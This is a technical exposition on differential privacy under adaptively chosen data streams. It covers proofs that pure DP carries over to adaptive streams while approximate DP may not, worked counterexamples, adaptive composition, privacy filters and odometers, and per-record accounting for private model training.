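Suppose M is (ε, δ)-DP for adaptive streams of vectors with norm at most 1. Training starts from a public model θ₀. At step t, M receives the clipped gradient of record xₜ at the model θₜ₋₁ and releases aₜ. The optimiser then computes θₜ from θ₀ and a₁, …, aₜ by a fixed rule, which may include momentum or a changing learning rate. We claim that all outputs and models together are (ε, δ)-DP with respect to the training set.

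To prove it, take any two neighbouring training sets D and D′. They agree except in record j, which is xⱼ in D and xⱼ′ in D′. The two datasets, the loss and the optimiser together define an adversary that plays round t as follows:

1. It computes θₜ₋₁ from the outputs so far, using the optimiser's rule.
2. If t is not j, it computes the clipped gradient of xₜ at θₜ₋₁ and sends it as an ordinary item. The record xₜ is the same in both datasets, so there is only one gradient to send.
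3. If t is j, it computes the clipped gradients of both xⱼ and xⱼ′ at θⱼ₋₁. It sends them as the challenge, with the gradient from D for side L and the gradient from D′ for side R.

When the side is L, the outputs have the same distribution as in a training run on D. The game and the training run both start from θ₀. If their first t − 1 outputs are the same, they have the same θₜ₋₁, so M receives the same item at step t and its next output has the same distribution in both. By induction, the full sequence of n outputs also has the same distribution in both. Likewise, when the side is R, the outputs have the same distribution as in a training run on D′.

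M's guarantee applies to every adversary, including this one, so this adversary's views under L and R satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality. The views contain the outputs, so the outputs of training on D and on D′ satisfy it too, and by post-processing so do the models. Since D and D′ were any two neighbouring training sets, this proves the claim. The same argument works for μ-GDP.

In the two-step example from the previous section, the adversary's challenge in round 1 is −0.8 for L and 0.8 for R. After seeing the output −0.5, the adversary computes the new model, 0.25, and sends 0.05 as an ordinary item. It doesn't need to know whether the side is L or R to do this.

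The two gradients in the challenge must come from the same model. Pillutla and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of sensitivity for training. They fix an arbitrary sequence of models, compute the gradients from D and from D′ at those models, and measure the distance between the two sequences of gradients. The sensitivity is the largest such distance over all neighbouring datasets and all sequences of models. If training uses each record once, this distance is at most 2, even if two actual training runs would drift far apart.

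If a record appears in several steps, the proof uses the version of the game with two whole sequences. In every round, the adversary sends the gradients computed on D and D′ at the current model. The two gradients differ only in steps that use the changed record.

The proof also covers records that respond to earlier models. The adversary can work out how a keyboard user would react to the latest suggestions and compute the gradient from the resulting text. If people react unpredictably, the adversary can simulate their reactions with random choices. However, the changed record may influence other people's records only through the released outputs, unless the definition of neighbouring streams allows other kinds of influence.

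Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, an engineer can also publish every tenth model, average the last hundred, or pick the one that does best on a public test set. Post-processing does not cover picking the model that does best on private validation records.

Training may choose its batches at random. In this proof, the adversary makes those choices, so they are part of its view. The resulting guarantee is valid, but it doesn't include the extra privacy from keeping the batches secret, which can be considerable.

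The game is stricter than any one training run needs. Training could be private even with a mechanism that fails the game, if the optimiser never produces the inputs on which the mechanism leaks, but proving this would require studying the loss, the optimiser and the data together. A mechanism that passes the game can be used with a different model or learning rate without a new proof.

### What the adversary knows

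The adversary in the proof sees every output and knows every record in the training set except the one in question, for which it knows both candidates. Jain and colleagues set no limit on its running time or complexity. They suggest thinking of the L item as a person's data and the R item as a dummy value, such as all zeros. Privacy then means that the adversary cannot tell whether the person's data was used, even if it knows fully how the rest of the stream arises.

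Few real attackers know this much, but someone may know almost everything about a small group, and a definition that assumed attackers knew less would have to rest on a guess about what they will learn in future. Letting the adversary choose gradients is also fairly realistic in federated learning, where a phone under an attacker's control can send any vector. The only limit is on the vector's norm, so the server must do the clipping itself rather than rely on the phones.

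The adversary does not know the side or the mechanism's noise. If it knew the noise in the three-round example, it could subtract 0.4 from the second output, 1.4, and recover the item, 1, which reveals the side. The random seed that generates the noise is therefore as sensitive as the data, and it must stay secret for as long as the outputs are available, even after training ends.

The adversary also has no access to the mechanism's memory. Dwork and colleagues considered a stronger condition, pan-privacy, which also protects people if someone inspects the algorithm's internal state, for example under a subpoena. Their counter for streams of zeros and ones remains private after one such intrusion. Privacy in the adaptive game does not guarantee protection against intrusions. A correlated noise mechanism may keep old noise in memory to cancel it later, and an intruder who found that noise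 could subtract it from published outputs.

### How the definition developed

Researchers relied on privacy for adaptive streams years before anyone gave it a general definition. In 2013, Smith and Thakurta studied an algorithm that receives one person's loss function at a time, in *(Nearly) Optimal Algorithms for Private Online Learning in Full-information and Bandit Settings*. The algorithm computes the gradient of that loss at its current model, adds the gradient to a noisy running sum, and uses the sum to choose its next model. They point out that changing one loss also changes every later gradient, and their proof handles this by treating the earlier outputs as given.

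According to a footnote in the paper, the standard definition covers only streams fixed in advance, and the paper's algorithms satisfy a stronger, adaptive version. The paper does not explicitly define the adaptive version, although its privacy proofs use it.

*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (2019) contains a game close to this one. Sage is a system for companies that keep training new models on a growing database. It divides the data into blocks, such as one for each day, and tracks each block's privacy loss. The paper gives the example of a recommendation model whose suggestions influence what users do next, and therefore the data that later models learn from.

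In the Sage game, the adversary first chooses the block it wants to attack. When that block arrives, the adversary supplies two neighbouring versions of it, and a hidden bit determines which one the system uses. Every other new block may depend on earlier outputs and on the outside world. In each round, the adversary chooses a computation, its privacy parameters and the blocks it runs on. The system refuses any computation that would exceed a block's privacy limit.

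Like the later game of Jain and colleagues, the Sage game has a hidden side and adaptive data, but it is narrower in two ways. The adversary must choose its target before seeing any output, whereas in the later game it can wait. More importantly, each computation must be differentially private by itself, as in a 2010 game for combining separate private computations. A correlated noise mechanism does not meet this condition because it reuses noise from earlier steps. Jain and colleagues do not impose the condition, so the mechanism may carry any internal state from one round to the next.

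Jain and colleagues first posted their definition in December 2021 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2023. DP-FTRL, the correlated noise method behind Google's keyboard models, had appeared earlier in 2021, and they note that their analysis applies to it. Denisov and colleagues followed in 2022 with the version in which the adversary builds two whole sequences.

Bun and colleagues (2026) say the 2013 paper and the Sage paper both considered the adaptive setting implicitly, and they credit Jain and colleagues with the formal definition. This is slightly unfair to the Sage paper, which sets out its game line by line, though that game defines privacy for only one kind of system. Bun and colleagues use the original form of the one-challenge game.

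## Which guarantees for fixed streams carry over, and which fail

If a guarantee for fixed streams implies the same guarantee in the adaptive game, it does not have to be proved again. Denisov and colleagues settled the two main cases in 2022. Pure DP always carries over, with the same ε. Approximate DP does not always carry over, because a mechanism can have a tiny δ on every fixed stream and still reveal a person's data to an adversary that chooses later inputs based on earlier outputs.

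### Pure DP carries over

Let M be (ε, 0)-DP for fixed streams. Take any adversary in the version of the game with two sequences, where M receives the items of G on side L and the items of H on side R. Consider one particular view that the adversary might end up with. It contains both sequences and the outputs a₁, …, aₙ. Two kinds of probability determine how likely this view is:

- pₜ is the probability that the adversary sends the pair (gₜ, hₜ), given everything in the view before round t.
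- qₜ(G) is the probability that M releases aₜ, given that it has received g₁, …, gₜ and released a₁, …, aₜ₋₁.

The adversary and the mechanism take turns, so the probability of the whole view is a product of these terms:

Pr[view on side L] = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ) · (q₁(G) · q₂(G) · … · qₙ(G)),

Pr[view on side R] = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ) · (q₁(H) · q₂(H) · … · qₙ(H)).

The adversary never sees the side, so its next message depends only on what it has sent and received so far, all of which the view determines. The adversary's terms are therefore the same in both lines and cancel when we divide one line by the other.

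Only the mechanism's terms are left. By the chain rule of probability, q₁(G) · … · qₙ(G) is the probability that M releases a₁, …, aₙ when someone runs it on G as an ordinary fixed stream. Therefore

Pr[view on side L] / Pr[view on side R] = Pr[M(G) = (a₁, …, aₙ)] / Pr[M(H) = (a₁, …, aₙ)] ≤ e^ε.

The last step uses the guarantee for fixed streams, which applies because the game's rules ensure that G and H are neighbours. Summing the probabilities of all views in a set S gives the inequality that the game requires. For continuous outputs, densities replace probabilities.

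Pure DP bounds the ratio for every neighbouring pair and every output sequence. The bound therefore holds for whichever G, H and output sequence the game produces, even though G and H aren't known until the game ends.

For example, suppose M receives bits and flips each one with probability 1/4 before releasing it, which gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The adversary issues its challenge in round 1, with 1 for L and 0 for R, and sends the first output back as the second item. If it sees the outputs 1 and 1, the stream was (1, 1) on side L or (0, 1) on side R, and the outputs had probability 9/16 or 3/16 respectively. If it sees 0 and 0, the stream was (1, 0) or (0, 0), with probability 3/16 or 9/16. The two views involve different pairs of streams, but no view is more than three times as likely on one side as on the other.

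The proof doesn't depend on how M works internally. M may keep hidden state between rounds, reuse old noise or change its behaviour after an unusual input. If M is pure DP on fixed streams, it is also pure DP in the adaptive game.

Private training rarely benefits from this, because pure DP requires a lot of noise in high dimensions. Two gradients with Euclidean norm at most 1 are at most 2 apart in that norm, but with a million parameters their L1 distance can reach 2,000. To give ε = 1, Laplace noise then needs a standard deviation of about 2,800 in every coordinate, while Gaussian noise needs only 2 to give μ = 1. Clipping the L1 norm to 1 would reduce the noise, but it would also shrink a gradient spread evenly over all the parameters to a Euclidean norm of 0.001.

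### Why the proof fails when δ is above 0

Approximate DP lets some outputs break the multiplicative bound, provided that they are rare enough in total. For two fixed streams G and H, define the excess of an output sequence a as

Pr[M(G) = a] − e^ε · Pr[M(H) = a],

or as zero if this difference is negative. M is (ε, δ)-DP for fixed streams exactly when, for every neighbouring pair, the excesses of all output sequences add up to at most δ.

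In the game, an adaptive adversary chooses later items after seeing earlier outputs, so different output sequences correspond to different pairs of streams. An output sequence's excess is the amount, if any, by which its probability under one stream exceeds e^ε times its probability under the other. The guarantee for fixed streams limits the total excess for any one pair, but it doesn't limit the total in the game, which combines excesses from many pairs. After each output, the adversary can choose later items that lead to the pair for which that output is most revealing. Pure DP avoids the problem because every excess is zero.

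Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their mechanism receives two bits and releases two bits, with fresh randomness in each round. In round 1 it releases 1 with probability 0.68 if the first item is 0, and with probability 0.65 if the first item is 1. The probability that it releases 1 in round 2 depends on both items:

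| | Second item 0 | Second item 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First item 0 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| First item 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Suppose the adversary issues its challenge in round 1, with 0 for L and 1 for R. With ε = 0, the excesses add up as follows:

| | Second item 0 | Second item 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First output 0 | 0.0231 | 0.0040 |
| First output 1 | 0.0669 | 0.0760 |
| Total | 0.0900 | 0.0800 |

An adversary who fixes the second item in advance has to take a whole column, so the total is at most 0.09. Streams that differ in the second item also give at most 0.09, so the mechanism is (0, 0.09)-DP for fixed streams. An adaptive adversary can send the first output back as the second item and so get the larger number in each row. The total is then 0.0231 + 0.0760 = 0.0991, which exceeds the fixed-stream bound of 0.09.

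The increase is small because this adversary has only two options. If a strategy can lead to at most K different pairs of streams, each pair contributes at most δ, so the guarantee still holds against that strategy with the same ε and with Kδ in place of δ. Here K is 2, so the new δ is at most 0.18. This crude bound could be useful for a few rounds of yes-or-no data, but for gradients with a million coordinates, K is so large that the bound guarantees no privacy.

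### A random string that unlocks the data

Bun and colleagues describe a mechanism whose privacy guarantee for fixed streams fails completely when inputs depend on earlier outputs. In a version where the items are 40-bit strings, the mechanism releases a random 40-bit string r after the first item arrives. It then releases 0 in every round unless the new item equals r, in which case it publishes everything it has received.

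On fixed streams this is very safe. Two neighbouring streams of 10,000 items contain at most 10,000 different strings between them after the first round. Unless r is one of these, the outputs are the same for both streams. There are 2⁴⁰ possible strings, or about 1.1 trillion, so the probability of a match is at most

10,000 / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁹.

The mechanism is therefore (0, δ)-DP for fixed streams with δ of about 9 in a billion.

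An adaptive adversary issues its challenge in round 1, reads r from the first output instead of having to guess it, and sends r as the second item. The mechanism then publishes the first item, which reveals the side with certainty. In the game, the mechanism satisfies the definition only with δ = 1, which gives no protection.

A smaller δ would not stop the attack. With 400-bit strings, δ for 10,000 fixed items falls below 10⁻¹¹⁶, but the attack still works every time. The usual advice to set δ below one over the number of records doesn't protect against it either, because δ measures how often a fixed stream meets the bad event by chance, and the adversary causes that event deliberately.

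Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (2024), in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms*, give a similar example with a random number between 1 and 1/δ. They call it artificial, and anyone reading the code would notice the problem. But they also show that adaptivity can break a much more ordinary argument. Suppose a company divides people into groups and runs a separate mechanism on each group. If the data are fixed in advance, changing one person's data affects only one mechanism, so the combined guarantee is as good as that of a single mechanism. They prove that this remains true for pure DP when an adversary chooses the data adaptively, but not for approximate DP when the number of mechanisms is unlimited.

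For example, each mechanism could first issue a warning with probability one in a million, and then publish the next item it receives if it has issued the warning. On its own, each mechanism is private with δ = 10⁻⁶, even in the adaptive game. But an adversary that can start new mechanisms can wait until one issues a warning and then place its challenge there. With a million mechanisms, it succeeds about 63% of the time. Henzinger and colleagues prove a replacement bound that depends on the product of 1 − δ over all mechanisms, which in this example is the probability that no mechanism issues a warning.

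### Noise with a weak direction

Such failures can occur without a deliberate trap, even in a mechanism that only adds noise. Denisov and colleagues show this with a mechanism that runs for two rounds and adds noise to vectors with d coordinates. To keep the example simple, the first item is always zero, so the first release is pure noise. The second item is any vector of norm at most 1.

The first noise vector is ordinary Gaussian noise, with the same standard deviation s in every direction. The second noise vector also has standard deviation s in every direction except one. Along the direction of the first noise vector, its standard deviation is only ηs, where

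η = 5√(ln d / d).

(The paper prints 5√(log d)/d, but this doesn't fit its own estimate that the first noise vector has length of about √d before scaling.)

With d = 1,000,000 and s = 5, η is about 0.0186, so the noise in the weak direction has a standard deviation of only 0.093. This direction is random and does not exist until the mechanism draws its first noise vector.

Take two candidates for the second item that are 2 apart, the largest possible distance. If someone fixed them in advance, the difference between them almost certainly has very little to do with the weak direction, because two unrelated directions in a million dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The part of the difference along the weak direction is typically about 2/√d = 0.002. Each part of the difference counts relative to the noise that hides it:

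- The part along the weak direction is 0.002/0.093 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations.
- The rest is 2/5 = 0.4 standard deviations.

Together they give √(0.4² + 0.02²), which is still about 0.4, so the difference is as hard to detect as under ordinary Gaussian noise with μ = 0.4. The weak direction could by chance line up better with the difference, but the probability that the combined figure exceeds 0.5 is below 10⁻⁴³. The mechanism is therefore (2, 10⁻⁵)-DP for fixed streams, with some margin.

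An adaptive adversary sees the first release, which points along the weak direction. It rescales this vector to length 1 and sends the result as the item for L and its negative as the item for R. The two items are again 2 apart, but now the whole difference lies where the noise is weakest, and

2 / 0.093 ≈ 21.5 standard deviations

separate them. The adversary checks whether the second release points the same way as the first or the opposite way, and guesses L or R accordingly. It is wrong about 3 times in 10²⁷. The conversion from μ-GDP, with μ = 21.5, shows that even with δ as large as 1/4 the mechanism would need an ε of about 245 to satisfy the definition in the game.

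| | Items fixed in advance | Items aligned with the first release |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two items | 2 | 2 |
| Distance in standard deviations of the noise | about 0.4 | about 21.5 |

This contrast would not appear with the printed value of η, because the mechanism would not be private even for fixed streams. With d = 1,000,000, η is about 0.0000186, and two items fixed in advance would typically be more than 20 standard deviations apart.

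Tests could easily miss this problem, because each noise vector by itself looks like ordinary Gaussian noise in any direction chosen beforehand, and the two vectors are uncorrelated. But they are dependent, because the first determines the directions in which the second is weak. They are therefore not jointly Gaussian, so the theorem that guarantees privacy for correlated Gaussian noise does not apply.

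### From the examples to training

These examples rule out any general theorem that turns an approximate DP guarantee for fixed streams into one for adaptive streams. A paper that proves (ε, δ)-DP for fixed gradients and then applies the result to training has skipped a step, however small δ is. That step might be easy, but it has to use some property of the mechanism other than its ε and δ.

An optimiser would almost never hit the random string by accident, but training could hit the weak direction without an attacker. Suppose training uses the two-round noise above and starts at θ = 0 with a first gradient of zero. The first release has length about 5,000, so a step with learning rate 0.1 moves the model 500 from the start, along the weak direction. Many engineers add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, and its gradient pulls the model back along the same line. With a penalty of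 0.005 · ‖θ‖², this pull has length 5.

Now suppose the second record is one of two candidates. The first contributes a gradient of length 3, perpendicular to the pull, and the second contributes nothing. Clipping scales the total gradient down to length 1 in both cases, leaving a pull of about 0.86 with the first candidate and 1 with the second. This difference of 0.14 arises without any attacker. It lies in the weak direction and amounts to about 1.5 standard deviations, whereas two fixed gradients equally far apart would typically differ by only about 0.11.

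These counterexamples do not show that DP-SGD or the correlated noise methods in use are unsafe. DP-SGD adds fresh noise of the same size in every direction, so there is no direction with weaker noise to find. Correlated noise methods reuse earlier noise, but Denisov and colleagues prove in the same paper that Gaussian versions keep their guarantee on adaptive streams. Their proof relies on the shape of Gaussian noise, which the second counterexample was designed to alter.

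For mechanisms outside these families, Chan and colleagues offer a test. Their theorem covers streams that differ in one item and has two main conditions:

1. **Fresh randomness.** Each round's release depends only on the items so far and on random choices made in that round.
2. **Stable privacy cost.** Items that are the same on both sides may change what the mechanism releases, but they must not change how hard it is to tell the sides apart from that release.

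If both conditions hold, an (ε, δ)-DP proof for fixed streams of every length carries over with the same parameters. The small example with two bits satisfies the first condition but not the second. If it satisfied the second, the two columns of excesses would be equal, and the adversary would gain nothing by switching between them. The random string and weak direction examples fail the first condition because both mechanisms reuse random choices from round 1 in round 2.

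The second condition is easy to overlook. In an earlier version of their paper, Chan and colleagues required only fresh randomness, and they have since added the stronger requirement. They also note that a mechanism may fail the test and still be private in the game, but it then needs a separate proof.

### Whether some tasks force a failure

Each counterexample uses a badly designed mechanism whose flaw is easy to remove. The random-string mechanism would be perfectly private without its trap. The second mechanism would be an ordinary Gaussian mechanism if it added full-strength noise in every direction, and it would be about as accurate as before. The examples therefore leave open whether the problem is unavoidable for some useful tasks.

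Bun and colleagues pose the open question of whether there is a task for which every algorithm that is accurate and (ε, δ)-DP on fixed streams becomes "blatantly nonprivate" on adaptive ones. Informally, "blatantly nonprivate" means that an adversary could recover much of the private data, which is a more serious failure than somewhat worse values of ε and δ.

Pure DP guarantees carry over to adaptive streams, so a task is not an example if some pure DP algorithm solves it accurately on fixed streams. For the answer to be yes, there must be a task that only approximate DP algorithms can solve accurately. The Gaussian mechanisms covered by the Gaussian noise result must also be unable to solve it accurately, which excludes running sums of gradients wherever Gaussian noise is accurate enough.

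Another obstacle is that an algorithm can protect the data on an unexpected adaptive input by giving a useless answer, since the question requires accuracy only on fixed streams. Bun and colleagues found a task where adaptive inputs force a choice between privacy and accuracy, but the algorithm they use for fixed streams is pure DP, so on adaptive streams it stays private and may lose accuracy. The answer to their question is yes only if there is a task for which no algorithm that is accurate on fixed streams can stay private on adaptive ones by giving useless answers.

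## Independent noise at each step and adaptive composition

DP-SGD adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step, which makes its privacy on adaptive streams fairly easy to prove. Fixing the past outputs also fixes the current model, so the next step is an ordinary Gaussian mechanism applied to the training set. Each step is therefore private whatever the past outputs were, and the adaptive composition theorem gives the privacy of all the steps together.

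### The composition game

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan set out the game behind this theorem in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010). As in the stream game, there is a hidden side, L or R. Each of the k rounds has two parts:

1. The adversary chooses a mechanism from an agreed family, such as all ε-DP mechanisms, and two neighbouring datasets, one for L and one for R.
2. The mechanism runs on the dataset for the hidden side, and the adversary sees the output before making its next choice.

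The family is private under k rounds of composition if no adversary can easily distinguish its view under L from its view under R. The datasets can change completely from one round to the next, because the game is meant to cover a person whose data goes into many releases by different organisations over a lifetime.

In adaptive composition, a training run corresponds to an adversary that chooses the same pair of training sets, D and D′, in every round. Its mechanism for round t computes the clipped gradient at θₜ₋₁ and adds noise.

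Adaptive composition requires each round's mechanism to be private by itself and to use its own randomness, whereas the stream game has a single mechanism that may reuse old noise. DP-SGD adds independent noise at each step, so it fits both games, but a correlated noise mechanism fits only the stream game.

### The rules and a calculation

For pure DP, the ε values add up, so k steps with the same ε give kε. Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, calls this the best that one can hope to prove for pure DP. For approximate DP, adding up the ε values and the δ values is also valid, but it is often wasteful. Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan introduced, accepts a small extra δ′ in return for a total that grows more slowly. In a later form, k steps that are each ε-DP have a total of

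ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + kε · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

With 100 steps at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, this bound on the total ε is about 5.3 instead of 10. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) found the exact bound for (ε, δ)-DP steps in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, and some sequences of mechanisms reach it.

Gaussian DP has the simplest rule. If the steps are μ₁-GDP, μ₂-GDP and so on up to μₖ, together they are μ-GDP with

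μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²).

A step of DP-SGD that uses the changed record is 1/σ-GDP. A step that doesn't use it costs nothing, because D and D′ then give the same gradient. If a schedule fixed in advance uses each record k times, the run is √k/σ-GDP. With σ = 10 and 25 uses,

μ = √25/10 = 0.5.

The length of the run does not itself affect μ. A run with a million steps has the same μ as one with 25 steps if both use each record 25 times.

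It is best to combine the μ values first and convert to (ε, δ) only at the end, because converting each use separately makes the same training run look far less private. At a combined μ of 0.5, the conversion gives ε = 2 with δ just under 10⁻⁵. Converting each of the 25 uses gives about (0.42, 4 × 10⁻⁷)-DP, which adds up to ε = 10.5 for the same total δ.

### Why the losses add up

The proof follows the privacy loss of the outputs, which is the logarithm of how much more likely they are under L than under R. By the chain rule of probability, it is a sum with one term per step:

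ln(Pr[a₁, …, aₙ under L] / Pr[a₁, …, aₙ under R]) = loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ.

Here lossₜ compares the probabilities of aₜ under the two sides, given the outputs a₁, …, aₜ₋₁. These earlier outputs fix the model, so each side has a definite gradient at step t. Let d be the distance between the two gradients. The noise has standard deviation 2σ, so this distance is m = d/(2σ) standard deviations.

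Suppose the side is L and the noise vector is z. The output is then the L gradient plus z. To get the same output under R, the noise would have to be z + Δ, where Δ is the L gradient minus the R gradient. The loss is therefore

(‖z + Δ‖² − ‖z‖²) / (2 · (2σ)²) = z·Δ/(2σ)² + m²/2,

which is a normal variable with mean m²/2 and variance m².

In the worst case, d is 2 whenever a step uses the changed record, so m is 1/σ. The loss at such a step has the same distribution whatever happened earlier, so the k losses behave like independent variables. Their sum is normal with mean k/(2σ²) and variance k/σ². A single Gaussian mechanism with μ = √k/σ has exactly this loss distribution, which determines how well any test can tell the sides apart.

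If some past outputs lead to gradients that are closer together, the step reveals less. One could produce that step's output by post-processing a release with d = 2, so the bound still holds.

With σ = 10, one use has an average loss of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 uses, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The loss in a single step is mostly random fluctuation, which partly cancels over many steps, so μ grows with √k instead of k. Advanced composition relies on the same effect. A step with ε = 0.1 can have a loss of up to 0.1, but its average loss is at most about 0.005.

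### When outputs decide the noise or the length of a run

In the theorem, the adversary can choose almost anything based on earlier outputs, but not the number of steps or their privacy parameters. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) calls this an important and generally overlooked caveat. Its example is an analyst who keeps asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold. Each count has the same ε, but nobody knows beforehand how many there will be, so no fixed ε covers the whole procedure.

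If the maximum number of steps is fixed, a training run that stops early still has the full run's privacy guarantee, because stopping is equivalent to completing the run and discarding the later outputs, which is post-processing. The ordinary composition theorem does not cover stopping after 16 of 25 steps and using the remaining privacy budget for something else, or reducing the noise midway because progress has stalled. If every step could use either σ = 10 or σ = 5, the privacy loss would have to be calculated as if σ were 5 throughout.

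A **privacy filter** allows such choices within a budget set in advance. Before each step, it looks at the privacy parameters so far, including those of the proposed step, and either permits the step or halts the run. For Gaussian steps, the filter permits a step as long as

μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₜ² ≤ μ_B²,

where μ_B is the budget. The whole interaction is then μ_B-GDP, so this flexibility costs nothing extra.

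For example, 16 uses at σ = 10 consume 0.16 of a budget of 0.5² = 0.25. The remaining 0.09 allows nine more uses at σ = 10, 36 at σ = 20, or one at σ ≈ 3.3. The engineer can base this choice on the released models but not on the raw gradients.

We can prove this by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the claim holds for runs with one step fewer. The first step has a fixed privacy parameter μ₁, because it has no earlier outputs to depend on. Whatever it releases, the remaining steps have a privacy budget of √(μ_B² − μ₁²), so by assumption their combined privacy parameter is at most that. Both bounds are fixed numbers, so the ordinary Gaussian composition rule combines them into μ_B.

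The guarantee is always the full budget, even if the run stops early. For example, a run with a budget of 0.5 that stops after four uses at σ = 10 has a guarantee of 0.5. Reporting √4/10 = 0.2 isn't valid if the outputs influenced the decision to stop, because the run may have stopped when its outputs were unusually revealing.

A **privacy odometer** has no preset budget. It gives a running upper bound on the privacy loss, and with high probability the bound holds at every step simultaneously. This is harder to achieve, since an adversary can wait for a moment when the loss is high. Rogers and colleagues construct an adversary that asks for one noisy bit at a time, adds up the losses and stops as soon as the total is well above average. Advanced composition is valid at any one time chosen in advance, but it can fail when the stopping time depends on the losses so far.

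"Privacy Odometers and Filters: Pay-as-you-go Composition" proves that no odometer can match advanced composition in every case. The odometer it presents is worse by a factor of at most about √(log log n) for n records, and the unavoidable gap disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it usually should be.

For (ε, δ)-DP, simply adding up the parameters works as both a filter and an odometer. The first filter that could compete with advanced composition had large constants. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed them. Their filter permits pure DP steps as long as

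√(2 · ln(1/δ) · Σεₜ²) + ½ · Σεₜ² ≤ ε,

where the sums include the next step. Their proof combines the losses into a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. A standard result, the optional stopping theorem, then shows that no stopping rule based on past outputs can raise it either.

The table compares these methods for 100 steps at ε = 0.1, with a total δ of 10⁻⁵ wherever a method needs one.

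| Method | What may depend on earlier outputs | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the ε values | Mechanisms, parameters and length | 10.0 |
| Advanced composition | Mechanisms only | 5.3 |
| Filter of Rogers and colleagues | Everything, within a preset budget | 8.0 |
| Filter of Whitehouse and colleagues | Everything, within a preset budget | 5.3 |
| Odometer of Whitehouse and colleagues | Everything, with no preset budget | 5.8 |

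The last row uses the mixture odometer with its tuning parameter set to 0.1. Its figure is a bound on the privacy loss that holds with high probability, not an ε guaranteed before the run. When steps have δ above 0, the odometer also requires each step's privacy loss to stay below its ε except with probability δ. Ordinary (ε, δ)-DP does not quite guarantee this, and converting an ordinary guarantee to this stronger one doubles ε.

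These filters use only the privacy parameters to decide when to stop, and someone who sees the outputs can also work out those parameters. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) instead bases the decision on the outputs' realised privacy loss. This could allow longer runs, since the realised loss is often well below the worst case, but stopping can then reveal something about the data. The paper's filter satisfies (ε, δ)-DP because it accounts for this extra leakage.

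### Where exact accounting fails

A single μ describes Gaussian steps exactly, but other mechanisms need a curve that gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false alarm rate. When the parameters are fixed, software can combine these curves numerically with almost no loss. An obvious filter would combine the curves of the steps taken so far and halt before the combined curve crosses a budget curve.

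Two independent papers proved in 2026 that this filter can fail. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, trace the failure to curves that cross. Suppose the second step has two options, one that reveals more to an adversary who tolerates few false alarms and one that reveals more to an adversary who tolerates many. The filter checks each option separately, and both are within budget. But an adversary who sees the first output can pick whichever option is more useful after it, and this mixture can exceed the budget. The two-bit mechanism of Chan and colleagues failed for much the same reason.

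Gaussian curves never cross, because a larger μ makes detection easier at every false alarm rate, but the curves for Gaussian steps on random batches can. Tran and colleagues build a counterexample from such steps. Private training often uses random batches, so software that is exact for a fixed schedule may not be valid once earlier outputs determine the noise. Tran and colleagues also propose an approximate Gaussian filter for these steps, but in their simulations it understated the privacy loss when each batch contained 10% of the records. Filters based on zCDP remain valid but give a looser bound.

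Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that the failure is limited. For a budget of (ε, δ) and up to k steps of a common symmetric kind, the interaction still satisfies (χ(ε + 1), χδ)-DP, where χ grows no faster than log k. They don't know whether the logarithm is necessary.

They also give a safe way to use exact curves. After each step, their filter replaces the budget with a smaller one, chosen so that the step and the new budget together never exceed the old budget. The backward proof for Gaussian steps then works unchanged. With a Gaussian budget, this filter eventually permits about π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many small pure DP steps as a filter that first converts each step to a μ. For steps that are already Gaussian, the two filters are identical.

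### A separate budget for each record

So far, we have counted the same privacy loss for every use of a record, as if its gradient always had the maximum norm of 1. Many gradients are much shorter, especially for records that the model already fits well. In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic (2020) calculate each record's privacy loss from its actual gradients and drop the record from training once its own privacy budget runs out.

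The ordinary composition theorem can't justify this because it requires a bound on each step's privacy loss that is fixed in advance, and the length of a record's next gradient depends on the current model and so on earlier outputs. A bound fixed in advance would have to cover the longest gradient that any model could produce, which brings back the norm of 1. Feldman and Zrnic therefore proved that a filter is valid for Rényi DP, a family of privacy measures that includes zCDP, and applied it to each record separately.

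Here, neighboring datasets differ by the removal of one record. With σ = 10, the noise has standard deviation 20, so removing a record whose clipped gradient has norm r gives μ = r/20 for that step. A total privacy budget of μ = 0.25 then allows a record to take part until its squared gradient norms add up to 25, which means 25 uses at norm 1, 100 at norm 0.5 or 625 at norm 0.2. If a record is replaced rather than removed, μ doubles to 0.5, the same guarantee as in the earlier calculation.

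This works because the decision to drop a record depends only on that record and the released outputs. If one person's gradients could use up another person's budget, changing one record would affect several others directly.

The same idea works outside training, for example when a platform counts how many users take part in some activity each day and chooses the next activity after seeing earlier counts. If nearly every user takes part in at most s activities, the noise needs to grow only with √s, however many counts the platform publishes. The privacy guarantee holds even if some users take part more often, but the platform then leaves them out of the counts, which become less accurate.

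Each record's privacy loss must stay secret because it depends on the record's gradients. Telling people how much of their privacy budget remains, or publishing a list of dropped records, would leak private data. Dropping records may also reduce accuracy, because those with the largest gradients drop out first, and the model often still fits them badly.

### Mechanisms that run side by side

A training run may use several private mechanisms at once. For example, one might release noisy gradients while another releases noisy counts for adjusting the clip norm, like those that Xu and colleagues use. With noise of standard deviation 20, each count is 0.05-GDP, so 25 counts cost 0.25. Together with gradients that cost 0.5, the total is

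√(0.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.56.

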